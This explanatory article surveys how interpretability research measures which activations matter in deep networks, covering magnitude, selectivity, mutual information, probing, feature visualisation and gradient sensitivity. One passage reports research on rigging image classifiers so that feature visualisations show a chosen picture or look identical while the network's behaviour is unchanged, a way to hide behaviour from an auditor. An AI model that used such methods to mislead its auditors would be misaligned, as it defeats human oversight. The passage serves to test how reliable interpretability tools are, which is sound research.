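# What makes an activation important in a deep network, and how importance is measured and drawn

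## What an importance claim has to state

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the label "cat" or a prediction of the next word. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and the last list is the output. The numbers between the input and the output are the network's activations. They change with the input, and the input affects the output only through them. This is why activations are a main object of study in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

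A large network produces far too many activations to view at once, so most pictures of its interior show a small selection, often the "important" ones. Researchers may call an activation important because it is large, because it appears almost only with one kind of input, because the output is sensitive to changes in it, because it is assigned a large share of the credit for the output, or because removing it changes the output. Applying different senses to the same network and photograph can produce different lists of important activations. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), for example, reports three measures separately and uses "importance" as shorthand for the three together.

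### Neurons and channels

The basic part of a network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy layer whose incoming activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, and since this sum is positive, it is the neuron's activation. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. The first neuron is said to "fire", and the second is silent.

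Discussions of importance include both weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, whereas an activation is specific to one input. Engineers who prune a network (delete parts of it to make it smaller) have often chosen what to delete by the size of the weights. That may be sensible for pruning, but weights alone cannot show which neurons were active on a particular photograph.

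Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector at every position in the image. The detector's output is a grid of activations, one for each position, and researchers call the detector with its grid a channel, or sometimes a filter. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell of the cube holds one activation. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for a single position within it.

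Ranking channels requires reducing each channel's grid of activations to one number. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a visualisation tool for image networks, calls the rule for doing this a summarisation function. The choice of rule can decide the ranking. Suppose one channel fires at 9 in one position out of a hundred and at 0 elsewhere, and another fires at 0.2 in all hundred positions. The first channel ranks higher if the rule takes the highest value (9 to 0.2), but the second ranks higher if the rule takes the sum over positions (20 to 9).

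### Attention heads, MLP neurons and the residual stream

The language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token on its own, and every layer adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step from one layer to the next as

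r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP block (MLP is short for multilayer perceptron).

An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head combines information from the current position and earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the text, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A sentence that begins "The secretaries near the cars" needs the verb "have", not "has". Only attention heads move information between positions, so for the model to get the verb right, they must carry the fact that the subject is plural from "secretaries" to where the verb comes.

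A transformer's neurons, in the ordinary sense, are in its MLP blocks, which process each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each MLP neuron as a detector paired with a vector. The neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, multiplies the vector by that activation and adds the product back to the stream. The length of the added vector is therefore proportional to the size of the activation, and is zero when the activation is zero.

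Researchers who study language models also use "neuron" in different senses. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for a value that has just passed through a nonlinear function. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for any single number that any component outputs, so each layer of BERT has 768 neurons in its output and each attention head has 64. The word "unit" avoids this ambiguity. A unit is any part of a network whose activation someone wants to score: a neuron, a channel, an attention head, or a direction in activation space that spans many neurons. Its activation may be one number or, as with an attention head, a vector.

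### Logits, probabilities, loss and gradients

The last layer of an image classifier gives one raw score for each class, and the last layer of a language model gives one for each token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. If a network knows only cats and dogs, and its logits are 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the probabilities come to about 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For networks of this sort it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, here 0.13 if the photograph does show a cat and 2.13 if it shows a dog.

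An activation can change one of these quantities without changing another. If it adds 5 to both logits, the cat logit rises by 5, but the probabilities and the loss stay the same.

A gradient collects the derivatives of one such output number with respect to many other numbers. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the cat logit by 0.03, the derivative at that point is about 3. Software can compute the derivative for every activation in the network in a single backward pass, a sweep from the output back towards the input. This takes little computation, which is partly why so many measures of importance use gradients.

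### Why a picture has to select

A visualisation of activations shows their values as colour, size or position. *ActiVis* (2017), for example, describes a tool that lets the user pick a part of the network and then shows its neuron activations as a matrix, beside a projection of the same data. In the interfaces of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, hovering over a channel overlays a heatmap of its activations on the photograph.

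The difficulty is the number of units. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls the tens of thousands of neurons in an image network "simply too much information", and adds that even its hundreds of channels can overwhelm a user. *Summit* (2019), also about image networks, says that many modern networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Language models can have far more. Elhage and colleagues report that GPT-3 has 96 layers, that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and that the stream can have up to tens of thousands of dimensions in large models. A model with 96 layers and a stream of 10,000 dimensions would therefore have about 3.8 million MLP neurons. Each neuron takes a separate value at each token, so Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two different nodes. A prompt of a hundred tokens would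 then produce about 384 million activations, not counting those in attention heads.

Someone therefore has to choose which neurons to show. Sajjad and colleagues list some of the rules of thumb in use: picking neurons whose activation varies a lot across inputs, or hardly at all, picking saturated neurons (whose gradient is zero), or leaving out dead ones (whose activation is zero). The choice of rule determines in advance what the viewer will take to be important, and a viewer who sees only the finished picture can't tell which rule was used.

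### The five parts

Nobody could check the claim "unit u is important" as it stands. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, raise the same objection to questions like "What does this head do?" They propose naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. To name its estimand, an importance claim has to state the unit, the target quantity, the inputs, the reference state and the operation.

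Suppose a network labels photographs of animals, and one of its channels responds to pointed ears. A complete claim about this channel might be that, on a particular photograph, replacing its activations with their average over all photographs lowers the cat logit by 4. The unit is the ear channel. The target quantity, the output number that the score is supposed to explain, is the cat logit. The input is that one photograph. The reference state, which the actual activations are compared with, is their average over all photographs. The operation is removal. Changing any of these five parts gives a different claim, which may be false even if the original is true.

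An importance claim has to state its unit, which could be a whole channel or the channel's activation at one position. If someone replaced the activation only at the position of the left ear, the channel would still respond to the right ear, and the logit might hardly change. Specifying the unit also means stating the layer. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, split the network at a chosen layer into one function that computes the activations there and another that computes the output from them. They call this split a slice. A ranking within a slice compares only the units of that layer and doesn't cover units elsewhere that carry the same information.

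The target quantity, which Leino and colleagues call the "quantity of interest", could be the cat logit minus the dog logit. They explain that the cat score alone is used to study why the network labels the image "cat", while the difference is used to study how it tells cats from dogs. Many dogs also have pointed ears, so the ear channel might raise both logits by the same amount. It would then matter for the cat score but have no effect on the difference. Arora and colleagues use a similar target for grammar, subtracting the logit of the wrong verb form from the logit of the correct one.

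An importance claim has to state which inputs it covers, whether one photograph, all photographs of cats, or the entire dataset. According to Leino and colleagues, a single image is suited to explaining one decision, a class to showing what the network has learned about that class, and the whole dataset to finding units that are influential in general. These choices can give different results. A unit that raises the cat logit by 4 on half of the cat photographs and lowers it by 4 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it matters on every one of them.

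The reference state is the easiest part to leave out. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses the more common name, baseline, and suggests a black image for vision models and a zero embedding for text. Other choices are the unit's average activation, or its activation on a second input chosen for contrast. For the ear channel, a photograph of a car would make a very different reference from a photograph of another cat. The second cat has ears too, so the channel would take nearly the same values on both cat photographs, and swapping one set of values for the other would change little. Importance is therefore always relative to a reference, and zero is one of several options.

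That leaves the operation, which is whatever the researcher does to get a score. Four are in common use:

- Reading takes the activation's value as it stands.
- Differentiating takes the derivative of the target quantity with respect to the activation. The result is the unit's sensitivity, and *Choose Your Neuron* (2018) defines importance this way.
- Attribution divides the target quantity into shares of credit, one for each unit.
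- Ablation removes the activation, by putting a fixed or substitute value in its place, and measures the change in the target quantity.

A derivative for the ear channel would describe the effect of changing its activations slightly. The original claim was about replacing them altogether, and the effect of a slight change doesn't necessarily predict the effect of a replacement.

The operations also differ in how many of the other parts they need. Reading a value needs only a unit and an input. A ranking by activation size therefore has no target quantity, and calling the top units "important for the cat label" adds a connection to the label that nobody measured. Dhamdhere and colleagues observe that many papers have used the activation, or its product with the gradient, as a stand-in for importance. A derivative also needs a target quantity. Ablation and most forms of attribution need both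 a target quantity and a reference state, which is zero when a researcher sets an activation to zero, even if the researcher doesn't mention it.

The right operation depends on what the picture is for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recommends prioritizing activations to show what the network detected, gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and attributions to show what caused its present behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for the error of measuring one thing and making a claim about another. In its example, a researcher finds that a simple classifier can recover a concept from the activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

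Joshi and colleagues sort importance claims by the evidence they need. A claim that the ear channel fires on photographs of cats describes an association. A claim that replacing the channel's activations lowers the cat logit, on average over a set of photographs, describes the effect of an intervention. A claim that a particular photograph would have been labeled "dog" under some untried change is a counterfactual. Evidence for an association does not establish the effect of an intervention, and an average effect does not establish what would have happened in a single case.

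### Six units and one cat

In a real network nobody knows the right ranking beforehand, which makes it hard to see what a given measure gets right or wrong. An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, is easier to judge. This one has six units, A to F, and computes a cat score from them:

cat score = 2B + 3·min(1, C + D) + 4E + F

One image in ten shows a cat. The table gives each unit's activation on one particular cat image and its average over all images.

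| Unit | Activation on the cat image | Average over all images | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Fires at 10 on every cat image and at 0 on all others; nothing uses its activation |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | Enters the score with a weight of 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | Fires at 1 on cat images only; D can stand in for it |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | Fires at 1 on cat images only; C can stand in for it |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | Enters the score with a weight of 4, but is silent on this image |
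| F | 5 | 5 | Fires at 5 on every image |

On the cat image the score is 2·1 + 3·min(1, 2) + 4·0 + 5 = 10.

Unit A is the most active of the six and is a perfect cat detector, but it is missing from the formula because no later part of the network takes it as an input. C and D are equally reliable signs of a cat. The formula includes them but caps their sum at 1, so either one alone is enough to add the full 3 points. E has the largest weight of any single unit but contributes nothing here. F adds 5 points, half of the score, but would add the same 5 points for a photograph of a lorry.

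One can make some case for each of A, C, D, E and F as the most important unit, and B, which has no peculiarity, may have a better case than most of them. Three of the five parts of an importance claim are already set: single units, the cat score and one cat image. No one can say which unit is most important until the reference state and the operation are chosen too.

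## Measures that look only at the activation: size, selectivity and information

The simplest measures of importance use little more than a unit's recorded activations. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, stores the activations, and ranks the units by how large their activations are, how much they differ between classes of input, or how much information they carry about the class. These measures take little computation and can show what information about an input is present in the activations. But they take little or no account of the later layers, so a high score doesn't establish that the output depends on the unit, which researchers have had to test separately.

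### Three ways to measure size

The magnitude of an activation a is its absolute value, |a|. On the cat image from the six-unit example, A has the largest magnitude at 10, followed by F at 5, B, C and D at 1 each, and E at 0. Although A ranks first, setting it to zero would leave the cat score unchanged at 10.

Raw magnitude also depends on a unit's scale, which can be arbitrary. Suppose someone doubled B's activation on every image and halved its weight in the cat score from 2 to 1. The score would stay the same, but B would have a magnitude of 2 and rank above C and D.

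A common correction is to standardise the activation, which means comparing it with the unit's usual behaviour over a dataset:

z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ is the unit's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. A is 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation is 3 and its standardised score is (10 − 1)/3 = 3. C and D have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a score of (1 − 0.1)/0.3, which is also 3. A has lost its lead, but it still shares first place with two units that the network does use. F never varies, so its standard deviation is 0 and the formula breaks down. Adding a small constant to σ avoids this and gives F a score of 0, even though F supplies half of the cat score.

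Another correction multiplies the magnitude by the size of the unit's outgoing weights:

|a| · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights that connect the unit to what comes next. In the example this puts F first with 5, followed by C and D with 3 each and B with 2. A and E get 0. The measure looks one step past the unit, which is enough here to expose A. It would not always be enough in a transformer, where w is the vector that an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron could add a long vector in a direction that every later layer ignores, and it would then get a high score while having no more effect than A.

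### Massive activations

Some of the largest known activations are in language models, and they are harder than A to dismiss as a distraction. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. For a short sentence, each layer's output held about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of about 0.2. Up to four of them were far larger, and the largest was over 2,000. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median.

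These activations appear in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they occupy two dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They emerge in the model's second layer and keep almost the same value until layer 30. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they build up gradually over many layers.

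To test whether the model needs its massive activations, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They tried setting each one to zero and, separately, setting it to its mean over 100 text sequences. The table gives the results for two models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text (a perfect prediction would score 1), and accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

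| Change to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero destroyed the models' ability to predict text. As a control, Sun and colleagues set an equal number of median-sized activations to zero, and performance did not drop. In this case, ranking activations by size would have picked out ones the models depend on. Setting the massive activations to their mean, however, made almost no difference, which suggests that the models depend on these activations being present but hardly use their small variations from one text to another.

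F is a toy example of this. Replacing F with zero lowers the cat score by 5, but replacing it with its average changes nothing. Whether F or a massive activation counts as important therefore depends on the reference state. A picture should include the massive activations if it is meant to show what the model needs in order to work, but it can probably leave them out if it is meant to show why the model answered one prompt differently from another.

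Even a standardised score depends on which activations are used for comparison. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 over the 100 sequences and a standard deviation of 141. A value of 2,600 is therefore ordinary for that position across sequences, with a standardised score of about 0.3. But it would be an extreme outlier among all tokens, because most have no massive value in that dimension.

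Sun and colleagues also propose that massive activations work like a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. Once these activations appear, attention heads in later layers attend mostly to the tokens that carry them, and the contribution of those tokens to the heads' output is nearly identical at every position in the text. To test this explanation, they trained a version of GPT-2 (a small language model) in which each attention head had its own learned constant. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. They lacked the computing resources to try this on larger models.

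Later work has added detail about where massive activations come from and qualified the result for the mean:

- *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) compares replacement by the mean at two points in the computation. At one of them, perplexity stayed below 20 in all ten measurements. At the other, it rose above 6,000 in eight of the ten, and in some above a million. The mean is therefore a harmless substitute only in some places.
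- *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations in several model families to a single layer, from which the residual stream carries them forward. The affected token then has nearly the same representation in every later layer, whatever the text. An intervention that loosened this uniformity improved performance on several tasks, so a trained model may depend on massive activations without their being the best arrangement.
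- Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that one channel in the input to a particular feed-forward layer (another name for an MLP block) controls whether massive activations appear. Ranking that layer's outputs by size would put the massive activations at the top, but it would not reveal the channel that controls them.

### Class selectivity

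A selective unit responds to some kinds of input much more than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measure this with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to only one class. A has a mean of 10 on cats and 0 on everything else, so its selectivity is (10 − 0)/(10 + 0) = 1, the highest possible score, even though A does nothing. C and D also score 1. F has a mean of 5 on cats and on everything else, so its selectivity is (5 − 5)/(5 + 5) = 0, the lowest possible score.

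Morcos and colleagues tested whether this happens in three trained image classifiers: a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared that increase with the unit's selectivity.

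They measured the relationship with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. In the MNIST network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

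DeepMind (2018), where the work was done, wrote in a summary for a general audience that highly selective neurons are no more important than non-selective ones. Morcos and colleagues went further, suggesting that highly selective units might harm a network and that methods which explain networks through such units may mislead. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for units selective for simpler features. Some evidence suggests it doesn't. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

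### Damage to a single class

The target quantity in these experiments was the loss over all test images. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that this is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect. They repeated the experiment with networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and measured accuracy separately for each class.

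One unit in a network trained on the Places dataset responded to beds. When Zhou and colleagues silenced it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% when silenced. No unit in the three layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

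Both findings can be true because every class had the same number of test images, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the 365 classes. A drop of 23 percentage points in one class contributes only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to that average. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it damages overall accuracy. However, they found that removing more selective units did more damage to the class that suffered most. The worst result out of 365 classes might look bad after almost any disturbance of the network, so they also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. This damaged the worst-hit classes less than removing actual units did.

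Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accepted that a unit's selectivity is related to its importance but put the size of the correlation at only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a unit does not always do the most harm to the class for which it is selective. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate units for a picture of, say, the bedroom class, but each unit's effect on that class still has to be tested.

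The results for language are also inconsistent. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. But Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) got inconclusive results from removing a well-known "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative.

### Training networks to be less selective

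Removing a unit from a finished network shows how that network copes without it. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, since training took place with the unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened in the training. They added a term to the loss so that training minimised

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. When α is 0, training proceeds as usual.

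They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With ordinary training, the units had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and the network had an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to around 25%. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2% in accuracy.

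One possible explanation is that the penalty only spread selectivity over combinations of units, where the index would miss it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination of units. The combination they found was always more selective than the individual units, but its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had done more than spread selectivity out. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this highest selectivity barely changed with the strength of the penalty.

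The experiment in *Selectivity considered harmful* shows that image classifiers can do without most of their selective units if they train without them. It doesn't show that a selective unit, such as the bed unit, is unused in a network that trained normally. Zhou and colleagues' results are more relevant to someone who wants to draw a finished network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further, reporting a follow-up in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their input. It concludes that examining the selectivity of single neurons may be a red herring.

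### Information about the class

Users of the selectivity index acknowledge that a unit can carry information about many classes and still get a low score. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit fires at 1 on five of them and at 0 on the others. Its selectivity is (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9), or about 0.38, although knowing its activation halves the number of possible classes.

Information theory provides measures that take this into account. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reduces each activation to one of a few levels, in most experiments just "active" and "silent", and computes three quantities from how often each level occurs.

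**Entropy** measures how unpredictable the level T is:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The entropy of a unit's on/off state is 1 bit if the unit is active half the time and 0 if it is always active, like F. But a unit may vary for reasons unrelated to the class.

**Mutual information** measures how much of this entropy goes away once the class Y is known:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

The unit that fires on five of the ten classes has a mutual information of 1 bit. A unit that fires on only one class has about 0.47 bits, because it is silent most of the time and its silence excludes only that class. Mutual information therefore ranks the two units in the opposite order from the selectivity index.

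**KL selectivity** uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each class, it compares the unit's distribution of levels on that class with its distribution over all inputs, and keeps the largest divergence:

max over y of D_KL( P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T) )

In the six-unit example, unit A is active on all cat images but on only a tenth of all images, so its KL selectivity is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. C and D have the same value, and F has 0.

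Morcos and colleagues had already repeated their experiments with mutual information, and it predicted the damage no better than selectivity did. Amjad and colleagues found a reason. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, usually 50 networks for each setting. They ranked the neurons and removed them cumulatively, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random. Taken alone, this would suggest that the least informative neurons are the most important.

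The result changed when Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons within each layer separately. In networks with ReLU neurons, removing those with high mutual information now generally did more harm than removing those with low mutual information. The two rankings differ because typical scores vary between layers. Early neurons respond to general features that individually carry little information about the class. Later neurons are individually informative but often duplicate one another, so the network can lose many of them with little harm. A ranking of the whole network therefore puts the early neurons at the bottom, even though the later layers depend on them. Amjad and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

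This is a reason to select the top units within each layer when drawing a network, since a single list for the whole network would fill up with units from late layers. However, the pattern was much weaker in networks with sigmoid neurons (whose activations run smoothly from 0 to 1) and in networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training.

No score for single units can capture information that exists only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons, each active half of the time, and a class that is present exactly when only one of them is active. Knowing the state of either neuron alone leaves the odds of the class at fifty-fifty, so each has a mutual information of 0 with the class, although together they determine it. C and D have the opposite problem. They carry the same information and each gets the full score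 for it, so a ranking would list both without showing that one is redundant.

### Encoded and used information

Mutual information measures how much an ideal observer could learn from a unit. To find out what can be learned from a whole layer, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, for example, the layer encodes part of speech, but the model may not use that information. A probe trained on A would identify every cat image correctly, even though the cat score does not depend on A.

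*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the model's internal representation and measuring how much the predictions change. If the model was using the property, its performance should get worse. In the language model BERT, how well a probe could recover a property was not correlated with how much the model's word predictions depended on it.

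The same procedure gives the right answer for the six units. Setting A to zero removes all its information about cats, but the score stays at 10. Setting C and D to zero removes the same information from the only places where the network uses it, and the score falls to 7. A measure computed only from activations and labels can detect that a unit encodes information, but not whether the network uses it.

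### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Measuring selectivity requires a list of classes, and a unit may respond to something that isn't on the list. The usual alternative is to look for the inputs that activate the unit most. Feucht and Bau describe several ways to do this.

The most direct way to see what a channel responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and display the ones that activate it most, often with the most active region highlighted. Network dissection automates the interpretation of these regions. It marks where the channel's activation is in its top 1%, marks where a separate program has located a concept such as "snow", and divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. If they share 40 pixels and cover 100 in total, the score is 0.4. In one network, the method identified a snow channel, and silencing it lowered accuracy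 on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The match with snow only labels the channel, so the evidence for its importance is the drop in accuracy.

One can also construct an image from scratch. Feucht and Bau credit the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed to look for

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation on the image x. The constraint fixes the overall strength of the image at ρ, because otherwise one could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. The search begins with a random image. Software computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, adjusts them slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The result is known as a feature visualisation. In a network trained on handwritten digits, early neurons produced lines and curves in particular positions, and late neurons produced whole digits.

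Both kinds of picture show what a unit responds to. They are useful as labels for units selected in another way. The top images for A, C and D would all be cats, and they would not distinguish the idle unit from the other two.

### How reliable the constructed images are

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be wrong even about what a unit responds to. They added a small group of units to an image classifier and trained one of them to distinguish ordinary photographs from the artificial images that arise during the search, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. Its output switched the manipulated unit between two behaviours. On photographs, the unit behaved as before. During the search, it responded to a pattern the researchers chose, so the finished visualisation showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet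 fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a method that needs no such switch. The search usually drives a unit to much higher activations than any photograph does, so they added components that stay inactive at ordinary levels and dominate above them. In one layer of the network ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. They point out that a developer could use such methods to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor.

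These networks were deliberately rigged, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1. They used its final layer, where every unit stands for a known class, and checked whether a visualisation of "crocodile" activates the same earlier units as photographs of crocodiles do. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a crocodile visualisation was no more similar to a crocodile photograph than a pizza photograph was. This casts doubt on the visualisation's value as an account of how the network processes photographs, though it doesn't make the visualisation false.

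Top-activating photographs avoid this problem because they are the kind of input the network normally receives, so they would still have shown what the manipulated unit really responds to. Another objection applies to both kinds of picture. Geirhos and colleagues found that 156 channels in ResNet-50, or 0.69%, never fired on any image in the ImageNet training set. When they made feature visualisations of these silent channels, the images looked just like those of working channels, with textures and shapes that a viewer could easily read meaning into.

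Neuroscientists distinguish between a neuron's receptive field, which is what it responds to, and its projective field, which is where its output goes. Lehky and Sejnowski studied units whose receptive fields looked like those of edge detectors. When they traced the units' outgoing connections, they found that the units helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

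## Sensitivity: how the output responds to a small change

A measure that takes account of the later layers has to use the output as well as the activation. Sensitivity does this with a derivative. If S is the target quantity and a is a unit's activation on a given input, then

sensitivity = ∂S/∂a

This is the rate at which S would change if someone altered the activation slightly and left the other units in the layer alone.

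### How one backward pass scores every unit

One way to estimate a sensitivity is to alter the activation a little, run the rest of the network again and see how far S moves. A network with a million units would need a million such runs. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, avoids this by starting at the output. Suppose it has already found the sensitivity of S to every neuron k in one layer. For a neuron j in the layer before, the chain rule gives

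∂S/∂aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · gₖ · ∂S/∂aₖ

where wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and gₖ is 1 if neuron k is active and 0 if its ReLU has set it to zero. Say neuron j feeds two active neurons, with weights 0.5 and −1, whose own sensitivities are 4 and 1. Its sensitivity is then 0.5·4 − 1·1 = 1. If it also feeds a silent neuron, that connection adds nothing, however large the weight. Repeating this step back to the input gives the sensitivity of every unit for a small multiple of the cost of one forward run. The results apply only to the chosen target quantity, so a different class score needs another sweep.

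### Pixels and hidden units

Many image researchers know this measure as the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who noted that others had used a similar technique with Bayesian classifiers. They began with a linear model, where the score is w·I + b for an image I, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

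S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency map shows the size of w at each pixel, taking the largest value among the colour channels.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They took the most salient pixels as a sample of the object's colours, used a segmentation program to mark out the object from that sample, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had not trained the network on the positions of objects. The maps must therefore contain some information about where the object is, although the result also depended on the segmentation program.

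"Saliency" can refer to a score for pixels or a score for hidden units, and Dhamdhere and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The chain rule connects them. For pixel xᵢ and all the units j of one layer,

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂S/∂aⱼ) · (∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ)

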